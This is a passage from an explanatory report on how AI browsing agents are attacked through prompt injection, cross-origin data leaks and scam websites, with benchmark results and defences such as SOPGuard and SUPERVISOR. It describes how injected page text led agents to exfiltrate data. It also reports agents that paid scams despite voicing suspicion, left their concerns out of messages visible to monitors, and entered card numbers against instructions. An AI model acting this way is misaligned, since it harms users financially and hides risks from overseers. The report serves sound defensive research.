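Reporting relies on someone noticing that something was wrong. A person who typed a password into a strange page may have doubts a minute later. If an agent entered the password, the user may find out only when money disappears or a parcel fails to arrive, and by then the site is probably gone. The user also cannot describe the page in a report, because they never saw it.

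An agent could also provide more evidence than most human victims can. Before every payment, it can save the full address, the time, a screenshot and the page's text, which is very close to what ICANN recommends. If a check fails after the payment, the agent's software could send a report within seconds. No published study appears to have measured whether any of this happens in practice, or how registrars treat such reports.

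Cloaking weakens this advantage, because a registrar that opens the reported address may see a harmless page and reject an accurate report. The developer would have to include the saved copy and describe how the agent connected, so the registrar could try to reproduce the visit.

The existing definitions also assume a human victim. ICANN describes phishing as tricking someone into revealing sensitive information, often through a lookalike site. A page with hidden text that makes an agent reveal a password arguably fits this definition, but a page that makes an agent order an unwanted product fits poorly, because it doesn't imitate anyone or extract a secret. A registrar could reasonably treat the unwanted order as a consumer dispute and leave the page up.

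Thousands of agents that shop with the same model could fall for the same page within minutes, before the first user complains. Agents could report deceptive sites automatically, but thousands of reports would be hard to handle, and a fraudster could plant text that makes agents report an honest competitor. Registrars would need to group duplicate reports and demand evidence they can check before suspending a domain.

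The UK refund scheme lets a payment firm refuse to reimburse a customer who took too little care. That test makes sense for someone who ignored a warning on their own screen, but it is less clear how it applies to a customer who was asleep while an agent paid. The answer may depend on what the customer had authorised and whether the agent passed on the bank's warnings, so a customer without records of either would have a weak claim.

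## Agents and the separation between websites

Opening a deceptive website is fairly safe for a person who does not type in a password, pay or download anything. This is partly because the browser's sandbox keeps a page's code away from the rest of the computer, and the same-origin policy keeps the page away from the other sites the person uses. An agent that reads and acts on several sites can carry data between them despite the same-origin policy.

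### A bank and a hostile page in one browser

Suppose a customer has logged in to bank.example in one tab and opens hostile.example in another. A script on the hostile page tries to read the text of the bank's page. The browser compares the origin of the page running the script with the origin of the data, and allows access only if they match. Here the host names differ, so the browser blocks the request. The script cannot read the bank's login cookie either.

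The policy also applies within a single tab. A page can display another site's page inside an embedded frame, which is how many advertisements are shown. The visitor sees both pages at once, but neither page's scripts can read the other.

The separation between websites does not restrict what people do themselves. If a customer copies an account number from their bank's page and pastes it into a hostile one, the browser treats the action as intentional.

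The same-origin policy is better at stopping a page from reading another site's data than from sending that site requests. A hostile page can make a customer's browser send a request to their bank, and the browser may attach the customer's cookie, so the request looks like the customer's own. Banks counter this attack, known as cross-site request forgery, by putting a fresh secret value in their forms and rejecting submissions without it. The hostile page cannot supply the value because the policy stops it from reading the bank's form.

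### How an agent carries data across

Suppose the customer asks an agent to check a bank statement and then reply to a thread on forum.example. When the agent reaches the forum, the statement is still in its context, the text its model works from. If the agent includes an account number in its reply, the browser treats the typing as the customer's own. The same-origin policy does not apply, because no script on the forum has read the bank's page.

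An attacker can cause such a leak through prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in text the agent reads. The model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. Anyone who can post on the forum can therefore attempt the attack.

Security researchers have long called the underlying problem the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a computer system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

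A web-browsing agent acts for the user, with the user's logins. A hostile page cannot access the user's bank account itself, but it can try to get the agent to do so. The secret value in the bank's form does not prevent this, because the agent would load the real form, with the value in it, and submit it as the user would.

Prompt injection is one way to turn an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Deceptive sites can also mislead an agent without injected instructions, as ordinary scams do. The agent's authority determines how much harm follows. An agent without logins or private data in its context has little to misuse, even if it obeys every page it reads.

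### What seven agentic browsers could reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built pages about a fictional Alice, each naming different animals. One page mentioned cats and contained a frame from another domain that mentioned horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

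| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity's Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
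| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four products could both read content from another origin and write to a page, and an attacker needs both abilities. Copilot read other tabs freely but did not type into pages, so an attacker had no obvious way to use injected text to make it send the data to a site. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could also read the text in password fields, which appears to the user as dots.

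These results are for the products as of early 2026. Google introduced Auto Browse during the study, and before that Gemini could not type into a page.

### The Atlas demonstration and its preconditions elsewhere

The researchers carried out a full data theft only against Atlas in Agent Mode. Their test page contained a frame from another origin. When the user asked for a summary, text on the page led Atlas to summarise the frame as well and enter the result in a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker's server.

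In practice, sites with private content usually block other sites from displaying them in frames, and browsers restrict cookies in those frames. The researchers also reversed the attack, so that a frame stole content from the page around it. That version is more worrying because many legitimate pages contain frames from advertisers.

The researchers established only the preconditions for an attack on Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. These agents could read across origins and act on a page, but they did not obey the simple instructions the researchers planted, so an attacker would still have needed an injection that worked.

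In the researchers' tests, Claude for Chrome came closest to breaking the separation between websites. It is a browser extension that can access every site and run its own scripts on pages. A frame asked it to change the surrounding page, which the frame's own script could not have done. Claude asked for confirmation, and made the change after the researcher, acting as the user, agreed. Anthropic also blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks, which reduces what an attacker could reach.

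All the companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers call their injected text simplified, so OpenAI's objection to the demonstration has some merit. The test showed that Atlas would move data between origins once it followed a page's instruction, but it did not measure how often a more realistic attack would succeed.

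Sources disagree about the other replies. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity did not reply, while the Roesner and Kohlbrenner FAQ page says both that Firefox declined the report and that it did not reply. Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026) reports that Perplexity raised the same objection as OpenAI.

### Refusals and architectural limits

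An agent may fail to leak data because it never receives the data or because its model declines to pass it on. Firefox AI Mode is an example of the first, an architectural limit. When the user clicked its "Summarize page" button, Firefox built a prompt from the text of the outer page and left out any frames, so no injected instruction could have made the model reveal a frame's text from that prompt. Copilot's answers suggest a similar limit, because it did not appear to detect the frame in the test page.

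By contrast, when Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini declined to follow the planted instructions, the refusal came from the model. One of them responded that it could not follow instructions "embedded in web content". A model that refuses one wording of an instruction may follow another, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy in such products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

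Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of protection a product has. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included a frame's content in its summaries, but in the main experiments it never did. The researchers suspect that the model had access to the text but did not use it.

Memory can also carry information between sites without any injected instruction. Near the end of the experiments, Comet answered a question about Alice with animals from several earlier pages and conversations. The researchers also describe a risk they did not test. An agent might recognise a fake bank page as phishing but keep the page's telephone number in memory, then give it to the user weeks later when they ask how to call the bank.

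### Trail of Bits' trust zones

A frame and a form are only one route for stolen data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security company published in January 2026, offers a more general account. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which includes the conversation and the agent's working state;
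- third-party servers, mainly those that run the model;
- browsing origins, meaning the sites that hold the user's private data;
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and files.

Every tool the agent has, such as one that opens a page or reads the browsing history, moves data between zones. Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of unsafe movement:

| Name | Movement | Example |
|---|---|---|
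| Injection | External network to chat | The agent reads a hostile page or PDF |
| Context in | Browsing origin to chat | The agent reads the user's inbox |
| Reverse context in | Chat to browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to an account |
| Context out | Chat to external network | The agent opens an address on an attacker's site |

These attacks are more dangerous in combination. Injection alone can plant a false statement in the agent's answer. Adding context out lets the attacker extract the conversation, and adding context in lets the attacker first have the agent fetch private data from sites where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits carried out attacks of each type on real products. In another of its attacks, a page got the agent to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might later enter private information.

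Banning an agent from filling in forms would not be enough to prevent data leaks. An agent that can only open pages can still leak information by including it in the address of a web request.

Trail of Bits did not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether those vendors have fixed the flaws.

### How often private data crosses

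In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents move private data between sites. A flow is cross-origin if the page the data comes from (the source) and the page that receives it (the sink) have different origins. A cross-origin flow violates the same-origin policy if software makes the transfer automatically and without the user's authorisation. A person who copies and pastes the data does not violate the policy, nor does an agent whose user has approved the transfer.

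Their benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of source, such as banks, email and pharmacies, and five kinds of sink, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic. A typical run has three steps:

1. The user asks the agent to do something on the source page that involves private data.
2. The user asks for an ordinary task on the sink page, such as replying to a post. The page contains an injected instruction to reveal the data.
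3. The researchers compare what the agent wrote on the sink page with the data the attacker wanted, and count a violation only if they match exactly.

Atlas and Comet required manual testing, so the researchers ran each of the 50 source–sink combinations only three times. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet in 92 to 100 of 150, depending on the model. Three runs are too few to draw conclusions about a particular pair of sites, but the totals are high enough to establish a serious problem.

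The Comet result also shows that an agent that refuses one instruction may still obey another. Comet did not obey Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test instruction, but it often obeyed the SOPBench instructions, which were written to fit naturally into each page. The product and its models may also have changed between the two studies.

The wording of the injected text and the type of page strongly affected how often agents leaked data. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked data to the Reddit-style pages in about 20% of runs when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It leaked data to the Google Forms pages in 98% of runs, probably because a request for personal details looks normal in a form. When the researchers used software to rewrite the injected text repeatedly and keep the most effective versions, the leak rate on the Reddit-style pages rose to about 54%.

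SOPBench also includes tests without an attacker, in which BrowserOS leaked data every time. In these tests, the sink page displayed the source page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. An agent that follows this request literally will copy private data from the frame, so the 100% rate is not surprising. The researchers observed no leaks when the source and sink were separate pages and neither contained an injected instruction.

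All the attacks in SOPBench assume that private data is already in the agent's history. Starting a new session before visiting an unfamiliar site removes that data, unless the agent's memory retains it. But Trail of Bits' attacks show that an agent may also fetch new data from a site where the user is logged in.

### Asking before data crosses

One response is to check a page for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed almost no contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the type of site.

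The researchers instead propose SOPGuard, which tracks where the agent's data came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that text, such as a summary or an average, the model works out which earlier items it used. The new text inherits their labels.
3. When the agent is about to write on a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

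If $O_x$ is the set of origins on the text $x$, and $o(w)$ is the origin of the page $w$ where the agent wants to write, SOPGuard asks the user unless

$$O_x \subseteq \{o(w)\}$$

Text that combines a bank balance with a forum post is labelled with both origins, so the system asks the user before the agent posts it on the forum. A simpler system could label every new text with every origin the agent has visited, but it would ask far too often.

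In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to zero and made tasks only 2% to 6% slower. But transfers the user approves no longer count as violations, so the violation rate doesn't measure whether people would approve the right transfers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people overlooked security warnings and grew tired of repeated permission requests.

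The second step is the weakest technically, because it relies on a model that may have read the attacker's text. An attacker could try to make the model attribute the bank's data to the forum. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks, which succeeded only slightly more often than the original ones, though the researchers accept that stronger versions may be possible.

SOPGuard also covers only text that moves between origins. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SOPGuard against 56 attacks that included unauthorised actions and leaks within a single site. Between 53% and 73% succeeded, depending on the model. These are worst-case figures, since the researchers let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content. They also come from the developers of a rival system. The gap is still real, because a social media site may show private messages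 and public comments under the same origin, so the same-origin policy would not stop an agent from copying a private message into a public comment.

### Why a strict ban fails

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that does not depend on users' answers or a model's account of its sources. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent can contact only that origin, and if it contains two or more, the agent can't send any requests. The reasoning is that once content from several sites has mixed, nobody can tell which of them influenced the agent's next action.

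Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two televisions and asks an agent to compare shop-a.example with shop-b.example. Once the agent opens shop-a.example and reads the price, it can contact only that shop, so it cannot open shop-b.example. If the user instead opens both pages and gives them to the agent, it can report which television is cheaper but cannot put either in a basket.

A rule relaxed enough to allow the purchase must also allow a cross-origin flow. If the agent buys from the second shop because the first was more expensive, its choice reveals something about the first shop's price, even if the agent never types that price. This flow is harmless and is what the user asked for. SOPGuard would not interrupt it, because it checks only the text that the agent writes.

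Other tasks explicitly require the agent to copy text between sites. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a user who wants laptop specifications from several retailers collected in an online notes app. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in their benchmark, 22 need data to cross origins, and a ban on such transfers would make all 22 impossible. The team deliberately included these tasks, so the figure is not an estimate of how common they are.

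Comparing origins is also an unreliable way to identify dangerous transfers. SOPGuard compares origins, so moving an order number from example.com to www.example.com triggers a question even if one company runs both. Sending a home address to a shop is normal during a purchase but suspicious during a price comparison, even though the origins are the same. To distinguish these cases, the browser needs information about what the user's task requires. Google also bases its limits on which sites Chrome's agent may reach on what the task requires.

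## How agents behave on deceptive websites

An agent can lose its user's money without carrying data between websites. If the user asks for a television and the agent pays a fake shop, the same-origin policy doesn't block the purchase, because everything happens on the shop's own pages. Whether the user loses money then depends largely on whether the agent recognises the fraud and stops.

Researchers measure how agents behave on deceptive websites using a deception rate, the share of test runs on these sites in which the agent completes the harmful action. Published rates range from about 2% to over 90%. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, such as what the user asked for and what counts as harm.

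### The ScamWorld test

ScamWorld is a set of 363 scam sites rebuilt by Wu and colleagues. The researchers collected 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. They recovered 9,152 complete pages, nearly half of them from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. From these, they chose sites covering 38 fraud mechanisms and 26 languages. The recovered pages rarely included a working checkout, so the team rebuilt the missing steps.

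Every site in ScamWorld displays a "key red flag", a sign of the fraud that appears before the agent can complete the harmful action. One rental site, for example, requests a $150 deposit to a private owner through the payment service Zelle, and states that the deposit does not count towards the rent. About half of the collected scam sites already had a full or partial red flag, and the researchers added one to the rest. Without it, many scams would become apparent only when the goods failed to arrive, and it would be unfair to expect an agent to detect them earlier. But real scam sites don't have to display a red flag, so the scams in ScamWorld may be easier to detect than those on the web.

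Each run began on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking the rental. The researchers checked the site's log to see whether the agent had paid, submitted credentials or granted access to a cryptocurrency wallet. If it had, they counted it as deceived, whatever it told the user. If it stopped and warned the user, they counted the scam as detected. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to measure how often agents refused needlessly.

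In a separate experiment, they asked each model directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deceived | Scam detected during the task | Legitimate tasks completed | Scams recognised when asked | Legitimate sites called scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
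| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Across all six models, agents were deceived in 492 of 2,262 runs (22%). GPT-5.6 Luna's low rate is partly due to its limitations as an agent rather than caution. In 10% of its runs, it neither completed the harmful action nor warned the user, mostly because of those limitations.

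Most of these are their makers' smaller or cheaper models, so the results don't show how the most capable ones would do. Each model also tried each task only once, and some outcomes were probably due to chance. When the researchers told three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible, the average deception rate fell by only one percentage point, but 77 runs changed from deceived to detected and 61 changed the other way.

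### Payments and passwords

Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that involved payments, but in only 2% of those that requested credentials, card details or wallet access. By type of fraud, the deception rate was highest for investment scams (34%), goods that would never arrive (31%) and subscription traps (26%). It was much lower for malicious downloads (8%) and credential phishing (7%).

A likely reason is that developers train models to protect passwords and identity numbers, while users often ask agents to make payments. A request for $86.53 looks normal on a shop's checkout page, whereas almost any site would look suspicious if it asked for a wallet's recovery phrase.

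A minority of sites caused most of the failures. Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. The odds of deception were nearly ten times as high if the task involved money, and more than twice as high if the site had a plausible domain under its own brand. The hardest sites to detect looked like ordinary shops and requested ordinary payments, and page classifiers and brand checks also have difficulty detecting sites of this kind.

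The agents did little to investigate the websites. They opened a page with the site's terms, reviews or company details in only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived. After the red flag appeared, they typically took two more actions before the harmful one. When the researchers allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

The agents also paid little attention to a site's address. Hiding it made little difference, and only 3.2% of their warnings relied on the address alone. They judged sites mainly by the text on the page, which is the evidence a scammer can change most easily.

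### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

When asked directly, the models identified 97% of the scam sites on average. During tasks, they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of runs. They even identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

The direct question makes recognition easier, because it raises the possibility of a scam and includes an instruction to look around. It also led the models to call about 4% of the legitimate sites scams on average. If one site in 1,000 were a scam, that would mean roughly 42 false alarms for every scam they caught. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the models recognised the scams when they paid.

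According to the agents' own records, in 220 of the 492 runs where the agent was deceived (45%), it mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. One agent questioned a Zelle deposit for a rental and then paid it. Another noted that it would have to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and still paid.

Wu and colleagues found that in 317 of the 354 runs where an agent expressed concern but went ahead, it gave the user's request as its reason for continuing. They appear to define concern more broadly here than for the 220. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for any charge below it. For example, a user who asks an agent to book a rental for no more than $200 has agreed to pay up to that much for the rental, but not to make a separate $150 payment to a stranger that doesn't reduce the rent. An agent that checks only whether $150 is less than $200 will treat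 the site's terms as if the user had accepted them.

Given the same request, some agents concluded that it authorised the site's terms, while agents that stopped often concluded that it did not. The agents that stopped stated this in 1,230 of the 1,700 runs where they detected a scam. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

These explanations may not be what caused the agents' behaviour. For instance, an explicit budget did not clearly make a worried agent more likely to pay. Still, the pattern suggests that better fraud recognition would not be enough. Developers also have to specify what a user's request authorises and have the agent compare that with the actual terms before it pays.

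In 164 runs where a website deceived the agent, the agent raised a specific concern in its reasoning but left it out of every message it wrote. A safety monitor that reads only the agent's visible messages would miss those concerns.

### Why Scammer4U found much more leakage

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) report far higher rates in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*. Their benchmark, Scammer4U, has 91 deceptive sites. They gave each agent a user profile that included a US social security number, a payment card and a password, and counted a leak whenever any of this critical data reached the attacker.

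Without any privacy guidance, the leak rate was 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 61.0% for GPT-5 mini, 82.3% for Llama 4 Scout and 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. ScamWorld's agents, by contrast, almost never gave away this kind of information. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap:

- **Models.** Scammer4U used older ones. For example, it tested Claude Haiku 4.5, while ScamWorld tested Haiku 5.5.
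- **User data.** Scammer4U's agents held a full set of secrets and worked on sites built to collect them. Most ScamWorld tasks ended in a payment.
- **Sites.** Some Scammer4U sites contained prompt injection as well as ordinary deception. ScamWorld rebuilt scams aimed at people, and made sure a red flag was visible.
- **Scoring.** Scammer4U counted any critical item that reached the attacker. ScamWorld counted one specified final action per task.

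Nobody has run the same models on both benchmarks, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributes. But test design can clearly matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived by 6% of ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites, yet it leaked data in 49.9% of the CredLeakBench cases described earlier in which the user told it to log in.

Scammer4U's control results are harder to interpret than ScamWorld's. The agents leaked nothing on ten benign sites that requested the same information for legitimate reasons, and Scammer4U concludes that the attacks caused the leaks on the deceptive sites. But it defines a leak as data reaching an attacker, so a benign site might score zero whatever the agent enters. If the agents did withhold the data, they may also have failed to complete legitimate forms. ScamWorld avoids this problem by reporting how many legitimate tasks its agents completed.

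Scammer4U also found that agents often recognise a scam and comply anyway. One agent submitted a social security number and card details, then told the user that it strongly suspected the site was a scam. Roy and colleagues report that agents submitted critical data in 35.9% of runs where their reasoning showed suspicion, compared with 66.1% of runs where it showed none. In these tests, the researchers had told agents to stop and consider the site's safety before submitting anything. A defence that depends on the agent voicing suspicion would therefore miss many cases, and in the rest the agent might still submit the data.

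### How much warnings help

For three of their models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request: "Note: some websites may be scams; check before you pay or ..." The deception rate fell from about 25% to about 1%. On legitimate sites, the agents completed 3% fewer tasks.

Other researchers have tried similar advice with very different results.

| Test | Guidance | Harm without guidance | Harm with guidance |
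|---|---|---|---|
| ScamWorld, three models | One-sentence warning | 25% deceived | About 1% |
| Scammer4U, four models | Instruction to stop and consider the site's safety before submitting data | 73% leaked | 49% |
| CredLeakBench, four models | General advice to act safely | 54% leaked | 52% |
| 1Password's SCAM | A 1,200-word security guide | 65 critical failures | 2 |

The warning probably worked so well in ScamWorld because the models could already interpret the evidence on the page and only needed to be prompted to look for it. In CredLeakBench, even a careful agent could not identify the genuine domain unless someone supplied it.

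The effect also depends on the model. In Scammer4U, a phishing checklist reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's leak rate from 54.5% to 19.1%, but Llama 4 Scout's only from 82.3% to 81.4%. Roy and colleagues had decided in advance that an average reduction of 30 percentage points would disprove their claim that such instructions are not enough, but the largest average reduction was 23.3 points.

The last row of the table comes from 1Password, which wrote both the test and the guide. The guide may cover exactly the dangers in the test, so the drop from 65 failures to 2 may not hold for unfamiliar scams. The company's premise does agree with the academic studies, though. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, models that identify phishing pages almost perfectly when asked can still carry out the scam when they work as agents.

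### Requests that resemble the next step

Scammers can also add a harmful request to an otherwise ordinary task, such as a field for a bank card number at the end of a customer survey. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of deception on 500 tasks with five open-source agents, and the attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current products, but the experiment helps explain why deceptive requests work.

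The researchers described each attack with two variables. The first, $\alpha$, is 0 if the page's claims conflict with facts the agent already has and 1 if they do not. The second, $\gamma$, compares the page's request with the user's goal. It is $-1$ if the two conflict, 0 if the request seems to fit but goes too far, and $+1$ if it matches the goal. A case counts as an attack if

$$\alpha = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \le 0$$

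The results were:

| How the page's request relates to the user's goal | Page conflicts with known facts ($\alpha=0$) | No conflict with known facts ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the goal ($\gamma=-1$) | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Seems to fit but goes too far ($\gamma=0$) | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Matches the goal ($\gamma=+1$) | 81.0% | Not an attack by this definition |

Contradicting a known fact made little difference to an attack's success, but a request that fitted the agent's task was much more likely to succeed. In a smaller experiment, agents had to register a user for a course, and the form included an unnecessary sensitive step. The attack succeeded in 55.0% of cases without persuasive text, 78.4% when text described the step as necessary to complete that registration, and 48.4% when the text named a different course.

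Some tricks that work on people worked less well on agents. Urgent messages were the least effective of the five kinds of persuasion in this study, and Roy and colleagues found no clear effect from adding urgency to a page. False authority was more effective. Removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" reduced successful attacks by an average of 14.3%.

### SUPERVISOR

Wu, Hong and colleagues also built a defence, SUPERVISOR, which checks an agent's actions before the browser carries them out:

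1. It extracts facts from the user's instructions, such as the email address for a job application. It also sets limits on the kinds of action the agent may take and the sensitivity of the data it may enter.
2. When the agent proposes an action, SUPERVISOR compares the surrounding part of the page with those facts.
3. It uses a language model to classify the action and any data involved. A button labelled "Continue" may, for example, start a download.
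4. If the page contradicts a known fact or the action exceeds the limits, SUPERVISOR blocks it and records the reason.

This defence reduced successful attacks by an average of 78.1%, which would bring the overall rate down from 67.5% to about 15%. On 500 ordinary tasks, the completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and the agents took 7.7% longer. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt was the least effective of the defences compared.

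The test favoured SUPERVISOR because some of the instructions included the facts needed to expose the attack. In one case, the instructions specified that the official job application required no sensitive data, so a pop-up demanding an ID number contradicted them. Few real users would mention this. When a user asked only to "complete the form", SUPERVISOR sometimes allowed the agent to enter private data that the form did not need.

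It also offers little protection against a fake shop with an invented name. If the user asks to buy a television there, the payment matches the user's goal, and the page might not contradict anything the agent knows. This does not meet the researchers' definition of an attack.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer visitors into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a preselected box that adds insurance to a purchase. Dark patterns appear on honest companies' sites as well as fraudulent ones. An agent can buy the right flight and still pay for insurance the user didn't want, so a test that checks only whether it bought the flight would not detect the harm. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a benchmark for dark patterns, therefore scores separately whether the agent completed the task and whether the dark pattern steered it. It also includes pages without the pattern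 for comparison, and makes every dark pattern avoidable.

*SusBench* (2025) tests agents and people on dark patterns added to live websites. It includes 313 tasks built around 123 modifications for 55 shopping and other purchase-related sites. Adding the patterns made it possible to show every participant the same trap on an otherwise real site.

ScamWorld has no human participants, so its results can't show whether an agent is more or less easily deceived than the person it replaces. It includes one common dark pattern, a hidden renewal or extra charge. On the 31 sites where this was the main red flag, deception rates ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 39% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the online course site described earlier, one agent followed the fine print to the terms page, found the hidden membership and stopped.

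### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes the user's request and the page to the model and turns its decisions into clicks and typing. ScamWorld used the same harness for every model, whereas *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined six harnesses with seven models. Its 505 tasks covered harmful requests from users, prompt injection and deceptive website design.

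Agents sometimes avoid a trap only because they cannot operate the page. To account for this, the researchers paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task. If the agent also failed the harmless version, they left the case out:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

$A$ is the number of successful attacks, and $D$ is the number the agent avoided even though it could do the harmless version. Suppose an agent falls for 20 of 100 deceptive pages, avoids 40 and cannot operate the other 40. The unadjusted rate is 20%, but the adjusted rate is $20/60$, or 33%.

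The share of attacks an agent avoided depended partly on its harness. With GPT-4o, Agent-E avoided 83.79% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 only 42.89%. Depending on the harness, the newer models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 avoided 68% to 85% and 69% to 92% of attacks, respectively. Two commercial products did better overall than the open-source agents, but deceptive design still succeeded in 22.12% of cases against Claude Computer Use and 25.51% against Gemini Computer Use.

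A harness that completes more tasks is not necessarily safer. Skyvern 2.0 completed 85.25% of the tasks, more than any other harness, but avoided only 58.01% of attacks across all the models. Agent-E completed 61.33% of the tasks and avoided 79.76% of attacks.

Some agents completed harmful actions even on pages without deceptive text. These pages contained an unnecessary field or button. The text-only version of the Browser Use agent completed the harmful action on 41.27% of them, compared with 36.30% of the pages with deceptive text. Phrases such as "official update download" may have helped the model detect the danger. An empty card-number field on a course registration form contains no such clue, and an agent that tries to fill in every field will fill in that one too.

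Two harness features, page filtering and reminders of the user's original request, seemed to help. Agent-E passes the model only the parts of the page that appear relevant, which removes some hidden or suspicious content. In Agent-E, one model plans actions from a summary written by another, so a deceptive instruction that gets into the summary can look like part of the user's task. When the planner also received the original request, the share of remaining attacks it stopped rose from 19.35% to 43.59%, in a test of only 100 tasks with GPT-4o.

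An agent that at first withholds sensitive information may enter it after repeated attempts at the same task. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It first refused to enter the number because doing so was unsafe, and submitted the form without it. But it failed to notice that the submission had succeeded, so it kept starting again. On later attempts it dismissed the field as irrelevant, then decided it was necessary and entered the number. Its prompt had included an instruction not to provide sensitive information throughout the test.

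Rankings of harnesses may not hold across tests. Agent-E was among the most easily deceived agents in *When Bots Take the Bait*, where 70.6% of attacks succeeded against it, yet it was the safest of the six open-source harnesses in *Harness Matters*. The research teams overlap, and *Harness Matters* adapted its deceptive pages from the earlier study. Agent-E's ranking probably changed because the tasks and scoring differed, so developers should test a harness on the kind of work it will do.

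### From test results to harm

Security companies such as Guardio and LayerX have also demonstrated attacks on AI browsers. A successful demonstration proves that a product can fail under some conditions, but not how often it would fail, because the company chooses the page and may not report every attempt. Both companies have sold protection against such attacks.

The benchmarks do provide rates, but only for agents that have already reached a deceptive site. Suppose agents carry out one million tasks and 0.1% of them lead to a scam. This share is an assumption, not a measurement. With ScamWorld's deception rates, the number of harmful completions would be between

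$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.11 = 110 \quad\text{and}\quad 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.35 = 350$$

Even a very effective warning can stop many legitimate tasks. In the same calculation, ScamWorld's one-sentence warning would prevent about 240 of the harmful completions. If it also stopped 3% of the 999,000 legitimate tasks, about 30,000 would remain unfinished, or roughly 125 for each scam prevented. The 3% figure is uncertain because it rests on five unfinished tasks out of 159, and the disruption would be small if the agent only stopped to ask its user a question. Still, this is a good reason to reserve such warnings for risky moments, such as a payment to an unfamiliar shop.

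The calculation also assumes that scammers do not adapt. Many people may use the same agent, with the same model and harness, so a scammer who finds a page that deceives the agent can use that page against all of them. Scammers can run the agent themselves, try different versions of a page and keep the one that works best. Human victims differ much more from one another, and a scammer cannot test pages on them in private.

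ScamWorld gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The hardest fifth of its sites accounted for 67% of the deceived runs, which implies that agents meeting only sites like these would be deceived about 73% of the time, compared with 22% across all the sites. The 73% is somewhat inflated because the researchers identified the hardest sites from the same runs. However, it does not include any sites that scammers had tuned against a particular agent.

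## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

No agent recognises every deceptive page, so some defences restrict what a deceived agent can read, click or send. They follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires.

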